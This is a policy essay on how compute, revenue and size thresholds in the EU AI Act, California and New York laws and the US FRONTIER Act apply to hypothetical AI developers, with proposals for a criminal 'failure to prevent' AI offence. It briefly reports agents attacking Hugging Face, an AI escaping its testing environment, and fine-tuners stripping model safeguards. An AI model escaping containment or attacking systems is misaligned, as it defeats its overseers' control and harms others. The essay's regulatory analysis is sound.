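**More efficient training.** Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. If the open-weight lab repeated its training run a year later with the same compute, it could match a model that now takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The university could do so in a little over three years. The rate is invented, but any steady improvement eventually has the same effect. Heim and Koessler rightly answer that such progress is gradual, which gives regulators time to adjust the threshold, but the EU has not yet done so. They also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. Such gains would make the open-weight lab's model perform like one trained with 2.5×10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

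In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one so that it picks up some of the larger model's abilities. The Commission doesn't count the compute that went into the larger model. If the open-weight lab distilled the pre-revenue lab's model, it would count only the compute used for its own training run and to generate any private training data, not the 2×10²⁶ FLOP that went into the pre-revenue lab's model. This omission may matter less when a lab distils its own model, because the Commission treats most later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle.

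**Computation at the time of use.** A model can often solve harder problems if it works on each one for longer, or if many copies work together. This uses computation after training, which the threshold doesn't count. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face together, but the training figure would have been the same for a single agent. The graded defence in an AI offence could address this by requiring more supervision from a developer that runs many agents at once.

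**Specialised models.** A model designed only for a narrow scientific task may be dangerous despite using little compute. It may also fall outside the EU's category of general-purpose models, however much compute it uses, because the Commission excludes models that do only a few things well, such as forecasting weather or playing chess. Excluding narrow models from rules about general-purpose models is reasonable because most of them are harmless. But a legislature that wanted its offence to cover a model for designing dangerous viruses would have to name that ability in the statute. Heim and Koessler rely partly on other laws to control such models.

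A low threshold would catch more of these models, but also a great many harmless ones. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with other measures, such as capability tests to catch the most capable models and user numbers to catch the most widely used. An AI offence should therefore cover models above the compute threshold and use other criteria to cover dangerous models below it.

### The one-third rule for fine-tuners

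The Commission considers that a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indication is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. As Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains, the rule applies only to companies other than the original developer, so a developer that continues training its own model does not create a new one.

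The threshold is a third of the open-weight lab's 5×10²⁴ FLOP, or about 1.7×10²⁴ FLOP, which is roughly 17,000 times what the fine-tuner used. The chip that could do the fine-tuner's work in eight days would take about 350 years to reach the threshold.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model. For the fine-tuner, that would be about 3.3×10²² FLOP, still some 330 times what it used. This is fifty times lower than the threshold that would apply if it knew the original compute, which gives it a reason to find out.

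Hardly any modification uses close to a third of the original model's training compute. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training. Apart from one small robotics model, the highest figure they knew of was about 14%. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet its criterion today and says it designed the rule mainly for the future.

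A modifier that crossed the threshold would have duties only for its modification. It would add its changes to the existing documentation, and its copyright policy and published summary would cover only the new training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier would also have to evaluate the modified model and reduce its risks. The Commission's reason is that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the effect of such a large change.

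This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes. The large lab has to assess systemic risks, so it would have to consider what others might do to its model. The open-weight lab is below the upper threshold, so it has no such duty. When the fine-tuner weakens the safeguards on the open-weight lab's model, the rules for general-purpose models don't require either company to assess the resulting danger.

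The Commission could try to close this gap without changing the law, since the one-third figure is only an indication. But the general test is poorly suited to the fine-tuner's case, because a model that refuses fewer dangerous requests may be no more capable or versatile than before. Its "systemic risk" has probably not changed either, because the Act uses that term only for the risks of models with high-impact capabilities. The Commission would have a stronger argument if someone removed the safeguards from one of the most capable models.

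The amount of compute a modifier uses is a reasonable basis for deciding whether it should publish a summary of its training data, because more compute usually means more data. But a modifier can weaken a model's safeguards with very little compute, so compute is a poor measure of whether the model has become less safe.

### A rule based on behaviour

A better rule for an AI offence would compare how the model behaves before and after the modification, regardless of how much compute the modification used. The offence would cover anyone who supplied or published a modified model if the modification made it substantially more likely to comply with requests for help with a listed category of serious harm, such as attacks on computer systems.

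The rule would need a second condition, that the original model was capable enough for its help to be dangerous. A weak model that answers every request about explosives may provide nothing beyond what is in a library. To assess the original model's capability, the fine-tuner could usually rely on the open-weight lab's published test results, unless the modification was also meant to improve the model's performance.

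Whether a modified model is "substantially more willing" to answer dangerous requests depends on how the change is measured. Suppose that, out of 100 such requests, one model's refusals fall from 95 to 60 after modification and another's fall from 50 to 15. Each now answers 35 more requests, but the first answers eight times as many as before, while the second answers less than twice as many. A rule based on the proportional increase in answers would treat the first modification as far worse, while one based on the number of additional answers would treat them alike. Counting the additional answers seems fairer, because each may help somebody do harm. The seriousness of the requests should also matter.

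Small differences should not count. Models can give different answers to the same request, so a drop from 95 refusals to 90 might be chance. Refusals also depend on how the tester words the request, and a company could choose requests that its model refuses. A regulator could reduce both problems by keeping a large set of test requests and changing it regularly. It would have to keep the set confidential so that developers could not train their models to pass the test.

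The rule would sometimes catch people who meant no harm. A company that trains a model to write in its house style may weaken the safeguards by accident, and a security firm may want a model that discusses attacks so that it can defend its clients. Under a graded defence, both could avoid conviction. The company would have to show that it had compared its model with the original before release and dealt with what it found. The security firm would have to show that it had restricted access to people with a proper use for the model.

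Even a small firm could do the comparison, as the procedures suggested for the fine-tuner under the Bribery Act model showed. But hobbyists and companies publish a great many modified models, few of which will do serious harm. Limiting the rule to the most dangerous kinds of request, and to original models above a certain level of capability, would keep most of these publishers outside the offence.

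### Rebuttable presumptions in criminal law

Under the EU rule, the provider of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has to persuade the Commission that its model is not among the most advanced. Under an AI offence, courts could similarly presume that such a model was dangerous. The developer would then have to prove that the model was not dangerous or, failing that, that its precautions were reasonable.

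Human rights law doesn't forbid presumptions of liability. In Salabiaku v France (1988), a traveller collected a trunk containing cannabis at a Paris airport, and French customs law presumed from his possession that he was liable for smuggling. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation, but held that states must keep such presumptions within reasonable limits that take account of what is at stake for the defendant and preserve the rights of the defence.

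English courts take a similar approach. In Sheldrake v DPP (2004), the House of Lords held that a man who was drunk in charge of a car could be required to prove that he was unlikely to drive it. In a terrorism appeal decided with it, the Lords interpreted a similar provision as requiring the defendant only to raise some evidence for his defence, which the prosecution then had to disprove. The offence in that appeal, membership of a banned organisation, was so broad that it might have caught people who had done nothing blameworthy.

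An AI company is in some ways closer to the driver, since it chose to train a large model and knows it best. But a presumption is easier to defend when the presumed fact is usually true, and this becomes less likely as a compute threshold ages. If dozens of ordinary commercial models were above 10²⁵ FLOP, exceeding that threshold would, on its own, be weak evidence that a particular model was dangerous.

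The developer would also have to rebut the presumption at trial, after the model had done serious harm. A jury that had just heard about the harm would be reluctant to believe that the model was not dangerous. In the EU procedure, the provider argues its case when it notifies the Commission, which may be before training ends. The provider has a right to see its file, to be heard before a rejection and to receive written reasons.

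A legislature could avoid the difficulty by limiting the offence to models above a compute threshold, like the threshold suggested to repair the UK size test. The prosecutor would have to prove the amount of compute beyond reasonable doubt. The offence would cover the developer of a harmless model above the threshold, but that developer would need only light precautions to satisfy the graded defence. This is simpler than a presumption and leaves the developer with one burden of proof instead of two.

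If the legislature still wanted to exempt developers of harmless models from the offence, a regulator should decide before release whether a model is harmless. The developer could rely on that decision at trial if it had given the regulator complete information and had not substantially changed the model since. The Commission attaches similar conditions when it accepts a provider's arguments. Without such a decision, the developer should only have to raise some evidence that its model was not dangerous, and the prosecution should have to prove that it was.

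The statute would also need its own definitions, because the 10²³ threshold and the one-third rule appear only in the Commission's guidelines, which don't bind providers and expressly do not apply to other EU laws, including those on liability. With a 30% margin of error, a developer that honestly estimated 8×10²⁴ FLOP might have used 1.04×10²⁵ and crossed the upper threshold without knowing it. The law should protect a developer that made a careful estimate and kept a record of it, but still allow prosecution if the developer later learned the true figure and carried on as before.

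## EU relief for small firms and open-source models

The compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act don't depend on a developer's size, but other parts of the Act ease the rules for small firms and for developers that publish their models. Most of this relief reduces paperwork, fees and fines. A 40-person company that trains one of the most powerful models still has to test it, reduce its risks and protect it from theft. A graded defence should work in roughly the same way, though some of the concessions would work badly in criminal law.

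### Who counts as small

The Act gives relief to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and, since 27 July 2026, some of the same relief to small mid-caps, which have outgrown SME status but are not yet large. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Digital Omnibus, defines both classes using European Commission recommendations from 2003 and 2025. To qualify, a firm must be below the staff limit and within at least one of the two financial limits.

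| Class | Staff | Turnover up to | Balance sheet up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microenterprise | Under 10 | €2m | €2m |
| Small enterprise | Under 50 | €10m | €10m |
| Medium-sized enterprise | Under 250 | €50m | €43m |
| Small mid-cap | Under 750 | €150m | €129m |

The pre-revenue lab is a small enterprise under these rules because it has 40 staff and no turnover. Its $2bn in assets does not change that. The open-weight lab, with 300 staff and turnover of roughly €86m, is a small mid-cap, and the fine-tuner is a microenterprise. The large lab and the university are too big for any of the classes.

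The EU definition accounts for large investors better than the UK fraud offence, which counts only parents and subsidiaries. Under the EU rule, if another company owns between 25% and 50% of a firm, the firm must normally add the same percentage of that company's staff and turnover to its own. A technology company with 100,000 employees and a 30% stake in the pre-revenue lab would add 30,000 to the lab's headcount, and the lab would no longer be an SME. Stakes held by venture-capital funds generally don't count unless the fund controls the firm, so a lab funded that way keeps its SME status.

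The EU rule takes longer to reflect a firm's growth. A firm loses SME status only when it has exceeded the limits for two consecutive accounting periods. If the pre-revenue lab grew from 40 staff to 400 during 2027, it would count as large under the UK test from January 2029, but it would remain an SME in the EU until it closed its accounts for 2029.

### Paperwork, sandboxes and fees

Most of the relief concerns high-risk AI systems, a category based on what a system is used for, such as recruitment, policing or running critical infrastructure. General-purpose models with systemic risk are a separate category. The main duties on high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

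Providers of high-risk systems must prepare technical documentation showing that their systems comply. SMEs and small mid-caps may supply the required information on a simplified form that the Commission must produce. The independent bodies that certify some of these systems must accept the form. The form may allow shorter answers, but firms must still address every required element.

Providers also need a quality management system, meaning written procedures for testing, handling data, reporting incidents and similar matters. Under Article 17, implementation of the system should be proportionate to the size of the organisation, but every provider must "respect the degree of rigour and the level of protection required". Article 63 lets SMEs with no partner or linked companies follow some elements in a simplified way. Before the Omnibus, only microenterprises could do this, and small mid-caps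 still can't.

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision, following an agreed plan, before putting it on the market. Each member state must have at least one sandbox running by August 2027, alone or jointly with other states. SMEs get priority and normally pay nothing. The Omnibus also allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to open an EU-wide sandbox, where small mid-caps would have priority too. Under Article 57, a participant that keeps to its plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, but it remains liable to anyone its experiments harm.

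Under Article 62, certification bodies must also reduce their fees for SMEs in proportion to each firm's size. The Omnibus left that article unchanged, so small mid-caps pay full fees.

### Safety duties and the Code of Practice

None of this relief reduces what a developer must do to make a general-purpose model safe. The Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, reduce its risks and secure it, whatever the provider's size. The preamble states only that SMEs should have simplified ways of complying, at a cost that is not excessive for them.

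The simplified ways of complying are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can choose to follow to show compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure the most advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) allows simplified compliance for SMEs and small mid-caps, such as exemption from some reporting commitments. The pre-revenue lab might therefore send the AI Office fewer reports than the large lab, but it would have to run tests of the same standard.

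The Code probably helps small developers more by telling them what to do. The European Commission promised in its guidelines to focus on whether signatories keep their commitments. Developers that don't sign have to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code, and can expect more requests for information. A large lab can devise and defend its own approach, but a developer with 40 staff would be better off adopting one that officials already understand.

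According to the preamble to the Omnibus, the codes have limited legal effect, and signing one creates no presumption of conformity. The Commission may still treat commitments a developer has carried out as a reason to reduce a fine. Providers of models without systemic risk can also sign the Safety and Security chapter, and the open-weight lab would have good reason to if it might have to prove in court that it took reasonable precautions.

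### Lower ceilings on fines

For most breaches of the rules on AI systems, an ordinary company can be fined up to €15m or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For an SME, the maximum is the lower of the two. According to the text of Article 99 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Omnibus extended this lower maximum to small mid-caps, except for practices that the Act prohibits outright. The maximum fine for those practices is €35m or 7% of worldwide turnover, and only SMEs are limited to the lower amount.

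The European Commission's *Article 101* keeps the higher ceiling on fines for every provider of general-purpose models, although the Commission must consider proportionality when it sets the amount.

The maximum fines for four of the example developers would be as follows.

| Developer | Most breaches on AI systems | Prohibited practices | Breaches on general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | $1.5bn | $3.5bn | $1.5bn |
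| Pre-revenue lab | Nil | Nil | €15m |
| Open-weight lab | £2.25m | €35m | €15m |
| Fine-tuner | £15,000 | £35,000 | Not a provider |

The nil entries come from reading the rule literally, since any percentage of zero turnover is zero. An authority could order the pre-revenue lab to withdraw a system but apparently could not fine it, even though the lab has $2bn. The drafters presumably had in mind a small shop or software firm, for which low turnover means little money.

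The open-weight lab gains most from the Omnibus. Its maximum fine for ordinary breaches used to be €15m, nearly six times the present £2.25m. However, the lower maximum applies only to AI systems. If the lab runs a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office supervises both, but a fault in the model can still bring a fine of up to €15m. It may be hard to decide whether a particular fault belongs to the chatbot or the model.

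The rule also produces steep jumps in maximum fines. A company with 249 staff and €50m turnover faces at most €3.5m for a prohibited practice. With one more employee, the maximum would rise to €35m once the company lost its SME status. The Omnibus was meant to ease the move from SME to larger company, but it leaves this jump unchanged for the most serious breaches.

### The open-source exemption

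The exemption for open-source models applies to developers of every size. It removes three duties from the provider of a general-purpose model:

- keeping technical documentation, including test results, for regulators;
- giving documentation to companies that build on the model;
- appointing a representative in the EU if the provider is based elsewhere.

The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training material, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it.

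To qualify, the provider must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The information on use must cover at least the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and what someone needs to run it. The licence must also allow anyone to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The European Commission interprets these conditions strictly.

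| | Compatible with the exemption | Incompatible |
|---|---|---|
| Licence terms | Crediting the author; passing on the same terms; proportionate safety restrictions | Research or non-commercial use only; no redistribution; an extra licence above a set number of users |
| Making money | Optional support; premium versions; sales between microenterprises | Paid licences for businesses only; compulsory support contracts; access only through the developer's own paid or advertising-funded site |

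Collecting users' personal data in return for the model counts as charging for it, unless the data is used only to keep the model secure. A developer may check who its users are, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly.

The exemption's conditions are a poor way to identify developers with little money. A researcher who forbids commercial use of her model loses the exemption, while a company that gives its model away and earns millions from consulting still qualifies. This makes sense if the purpose is to reward openness, since other people can do less with the researcher's model.

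The open-weight lab could qualify for the exemption. Its £75m turnover does not disqualify it if the money comes from optional services, but it would lose the exemption if its licence required the largest technology companies to pay. It would then need the two sets of documentation and, because it is British, a representative in the EU.

Responsibility is harder to assign in the volunteer group. The Commission expects the provider of a collaborative model usually to be the coordinator, although it may be the group itself. One volunteer might therefore have to write the copyright policy and the summary of training data. The group could argue that the Act does not apply. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, includes definitions under which a model is placed on the market only if someone supplies it "in the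 course of a commercial activity", whether or not they charge for it. Releasing a model as a hobby may not count as commercial activity. But the Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market, so the group couldn't be sure that its argument would succeed.

The exemption ends when a model has systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission exempts open models because they are already transparent, so their developers need less formal documentation. That reason doesn't extend to testing a model or reducing its risks. Publishing the weights lets other people discover that a model can help someone attack a power station, but only after they already have the model. Compliance measures may also be harder to apply after an open release, according to the Act's preamble, so the Commission wants to hear about such models early.

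The difficulty is with open-weight models just below the threshold. Their developers have no duty to evaluate the models' dangers, and the exemption spares them from keeping records of any tests for regulators. As a result, anyone who fine-tunes such a model may find little safety documentation beyond a description of what it can and can't do.

A separate open-source exemption covers complete AI systems, except those that are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. If a company uses a free general-purpose model in a high-risk system, it and the model's supplier must agree in writing on the information and help that the company needs. The Act excuses suppliers of other free components from this duty. Under the Omnibus, breaches of the duty can now be fined. An open-weight developer often won't know who is using its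 model, so it is unclear how it could make all the required agreements.

### Compliance costs and objections

KIBV (2026), a German association of AI companies, complained that the original Act's support for innovation left out small mid-caps. It called other parts of the proposed Omnibus "meaningful steps". The European Union accepted the point about mid-caps, reasoning that these companies grow and innovate faster than SMEs but have similar trouble with administration. The law firm Matheson expects small mid-caps to benefit most from the changes (*The AI Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

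The strongest evidence for the start-ups concerns fixed costs. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A study prepared for the assessment estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it about €71,000 a year. Even the lowest set-up figure is a third of the fine-tuner's annual turnover, while the highest is about 0.4% of the open-weight lab's.

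These estimates predate the final Act and don't cover general-purpose models, so they are a rough guide at best. They do suggest that legislators targeted the relief more or less correctly. A quality management system is the requirement that could put a very small firm out of business, and SMEs can now simplify it. Small mid-caps have a much weaker case for the same concession.

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission wants to cut administrative burdens by at least 25% for all businesses by 2029, and by 35% for SMEs. Such targets can weaken safety rules, because officials can meet them by removing useful duties along with unnecessary paperwork. For example, the original Act required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The Omnibus now requires only "measures to support" their understanding, partly because the duty had burdened smaller firms. The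 change applies to all companies, so large labs also have a weaker duty.

Open-source developers can object that their exemption is hard to use. The guide *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) was written to help them work out whether the duties apply. The law firm Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* points out that the Commission's guidelines are not binding, so a volunteer could study every condition and still find that a court disagreed with the Commission. The complaint is fair, but the two remaining duties are light, and a developer unsure whether it is exempt could write the technical documentation, most of which it should have anyway.

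A critic more worried about safety could object that the lower fines make it cheap for small firms to break the law. For the fine-tuner, £15,000 may be less than the cost of complying. The usual reply is that a €15m fine would close the firm, and a firm that expects to close has no reason to care whether the fine is €1m or €15m. This supports fines that the firm can just about pay, but the cap is well below that level for a profitable small company. It also doesn't justify capping the pre-revenue lab's fines at zero.

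### Borrowing from the Act for a criminal defence

The Omnibus also contains a rule quite close to a failure-to-prevent offence. From 2 December 2026, the Act will ban outright any AI system made to generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It will also ban any other system if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

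Under the preamble, safeguards should be reasonable for the specific AI system, and they are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. When a provider has to respond to misuse, the law takes account of how it released the system, including whether it was open source. The test does not mention the provider's size, so a two-person company with an image generator has to meet the same standard as a large lab, and the open-source exemption does not help it.

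This supports the approach suggested earlier for the Bribery Act's first principle, that the danger should determine what precautions must achieve. Unlike Slabe's offence, the prohibition applies even if the system has never produced a harmful image, and its text does not place the burden of proof on the provider. But member states set the penalties, and according to the preamble, some may be criminal in nature. National courts may therefore be among the first to decide what counts as adequate prevention by an AI company.

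A legislature could also borrow the simplified form. The UK government would not suggest anti-bribery procedures for small firms, because that meant predicting what would succeed in court. An official form avoids that problem because it prescribes only how a developer records its precautions. For an AI offence, the developer might state on the form what harm it thought its model could do, how it tested for that harm, what it found, and who approved the release. A court would have to accept the format but could still decide that the tests were inadequate. Such a form might have helped Skansen, the office refurbisher convicted of failing to prevent bribery, to keep better records.

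The sandbox rule could also apply to failure-to-prevent offences, with limits. A developer that told the supervising authority everything relevant and followed its instructions deserves some protection from prosecution for the approved tests. The protection should end if the developer departs from the agreed plan or fails to report a danger it discovers. It should not cover the later public release, because the authority will have observed only a limited trial.

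The lower ceiling on fines should not carry over in its present form. It uses turnover to measure what a company can pay, which is wrong for AI developers that raise billions before they sell anything. A criminal court could also consider assets and recent spending on AI, and reduce the fine for a firm that really is poor.

Releasing a model as open source should not exempt its developer from the offence. The EU's open-source exemption excuses developers from giving officials certain information because they have already made much of it public. Liability for a failure-to-prevent offence depends on whether the developer took precautions, and publishing the weights is not a precaution. If the developer also published its test results, anyone adapting the model could see which dangers to check for, and a court could reasonably count that in the developer's favour.

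## US frontier AI laws, which combine compute with revenue

American lawmakers have mostly used two tests. A developer is covered if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's upper threshold, and its revenue or spending then determines how extensive its duties are. The pre-revenue lab is covered because it trained its model with 2×10²⁶ FLOP, but because it sells nothing, it avoids most of the duties that might show whether the model is safe.

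### Training cost in SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid causing or enabling catastrophic harm. This made it closer to Slabe's offence than any of the laws that followed, although its penalties were civil.

SB 1047 covered a model if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and the computing cost more than $100m at average cloud prices. It had no revenue test. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10m. Otherwise, the original developer still had to consider what the modified version might do.

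The cost test would probably have covered the pre-revenue lab. If the lab rented processors that each perform 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, at an invented but plausible price of $2 an hour, its training run would take about 140 million processor-hours and cost about $280m. The test used market prices, so a discount on computing would not have kept the lab below the threshold.

Newsom objected that SB 1047 applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. His objection was reasonable, but SB 53, the law he signed in its place, kept the same compute threshold and added a revenue threshold, which further reduced the number of developers with serious duties. In the meantime, an expert report had stressed transparency and reporting. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the report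 may have encouraged Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, to build SB 53 around those two ideas.

### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500m in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

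Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The codified text on CounselStack defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn in damage. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) treats large frontier developers' frameworks and reports as the main content of the law.

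The maximum penalty is $1m per violation, down from $10m in an earlier version, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The large lab takes in $1m roughly every ten minutes. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so California could not use it to fine the pre-revenue lab for ignoring even the basic duties.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely adopts California's definitions and will take effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and caps penalties at $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 has the same transparency requirements but adds outside audits of whether companies follow their own safety policies, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. The Illinois House passed it unanimously, and the governor promised to sign it. Because the bill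 applies only to the largest developers, the pre-revenue lab would presumably escape the audits too.

California's rule on affiliates closes one of the gaps in the UK size test. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines affiliates to include anyone who directly or indirectly controls the developer, and any company under common control with it. If two founders personally owned five companies, the revenues of all five would be added together. An outside investor's revenue counts only if the investor has control, so the pre-revenue lab would normally stay below the revenue threshold even if a large technology company held a 30% stake in it.

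A model's total compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning. Suppose the pre-revenue lab published its model and the fine-tuner modified it, supplying about one two-millionth of the total compute. The modified model would count as a frontier model, but the fine-tuner would not be a frontier developer in California, because a developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

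### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

Congress has not enacted a federal equivalent. The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as the frontier-oversight core of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released seven weeks earlier. In a statement published with the announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, co-sponsor Erin Houchin mentioned an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

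The bill text, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has three tiers. Each adds duties to those of the tier below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report when releasing a new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
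| Large | Over $50m revenue and at least $1bn of AI development spending in 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with it; report every three months on risks from internal use; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Over $5bn revenue and at least $10bn of AI development spending in 36 months | Give a licensed independent verifier continuing access, so that it can assess whether the precautions are adequate |

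An auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass, although the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements. The verifier, by contrast, must assess the precautions themselves and report at least every six months. If the developer were later prosecuted for an AI offence, the verifier's reports would be among the best evidence about its procedures.

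They would not settle the matter, because under the bill's unusual standard, precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to earn enormous sums could meet that standard even if its developer left out a cheap safeguard. Under the Edwards test from health and safety law, the developer would still have to add the safeguard unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

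To enter the large tier, a developer must pass the spending line as well as the revenue line, which looks low beside California's at $50m over three years, or less than $17m a year. If the pre-revenue lab started earning $5m a month, it would exceed $50m in its eleventh month. If it had also spent $1bn, it would become a large developer at the start of the next month and have at least 90 days from then to publish its framework. It would never become large in California at that rate of sales.

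The bill's spending threshold works much like the three-year spending condition suggested for the UK threshold. It counts spending on training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the developer accounts for it. It therefore includes safety tests, which the EU's compute count excludes, and this could discourage a lab near the threshold from testing. The bill counts only amounts "paid or incurred", so donated computing might not count.

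The federal bill's definition of an affiliate appears to contain a mistake. California's law covers direct and indirect control, but the bill refers only to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, the bill treats a company that owns a lab through a holding company as an affiliate, but not one that owns the lab directly. A judge might overlook the mistake in a dispute about reporting, but a criminal defendant could expect the benefit of any real doubt.

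It is also unclear whether the bill covers fine-tuners. It applies to an entity that "has trained" a model with the required compute, which may or may not include a firm that added only the last small part of the training.

Under the bill, the Commerce Department could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. Yet officials would have to consider improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. An AI offence should not copy this restriction on lowering thresholds.

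LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026. It had apparently made no further progress by early December. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What the pre-revenue lab would have to do

The pre-revenue lab is a frontier developer under the federal bill, but it can't be a large one without revenue, even if it spends its whole $2bn on training. It would therefore not need a safety framework, an auditor or a verifier, or have to report regularly on its internal use of the model.

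The lab would have to publish a report when it released the model, but the report might contain nothing about the model's dangers. The bill requires the report to include each risk assessment the developer carried out under its framework. A developer without a framework has no such assessments, so the lab could honestly publish the model's release date, languages and intended uses without saying whether the model can help someone attack a hospital's computers.

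If the lab never released the model, it would not even have to publish that. Its main remaining duty would be to report incidents, including those in internal use. The federal bill's reporting duty is broader than California's because it covers any loss of control, not just one that causes death or injury. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion under the federal bill, although nobody was hurt.

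The lab would have had even fewer duties under the earlier discussion draft. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that draft, unlike the state laws, applied a revenue threshold even to ordinary frontier developers. The essay *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* puts the draft's thresholds for its main transparency duties at roughly 10²⁶ operations and $500m in annual revenue. The sponsors later dropped the revenue threshold from the lowest tier, which at least brought the lab within the bill.

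In that tier, a developer that breaks the reporting rules can face a civil penalty of $1m per violation for each day the violation continues. A violation that lasted a year could cost $365m, which is 18% of the lab's assets but less than 1% of the large lab's annual revenue.

The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the developer's revenue. Wilfully violating such an order is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes these orders as the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on such grounds.

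An order normally extends to modified versions of the model, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. An unconnected person who had already downloaded the weights could therefore keep using the model.

### Anthropic's 10²⁵ proposal

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a lower compute threshold and a different financial test. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earns more than $500m a year from AI or spends more than $1bn a year on AI research and development. A lab with no sales could therefore be covered because of its research and development spending.

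| Developer | SB 1047 | California and New York | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | Covered | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer | Covered |
| Pre-revenue lab | Covered, at the prices assumed above | Frontier developer only | Frontier developer only | Covered if it spends over $1bn in a year |
| Open-weight lab | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
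| Fine-tuner | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| University | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Volunteer group | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |

The pre-revenue lab could still stay outside Anthropic's scheme. At the assumed prices, it could repeat its training run three times in a year for about $830m, leaving about $170m for salaries and other costs. Even if the lab were covered, it might face a penalty of zero, because Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for civil penalties tied to global annual revenue. The same would be true under some of the EU's caps.

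On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress. The company confirmed this, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, and said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the bill as those ideas translated into legislative language, which the company had shared with a few congressional offices. thezvi's critical post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes his statement at length.

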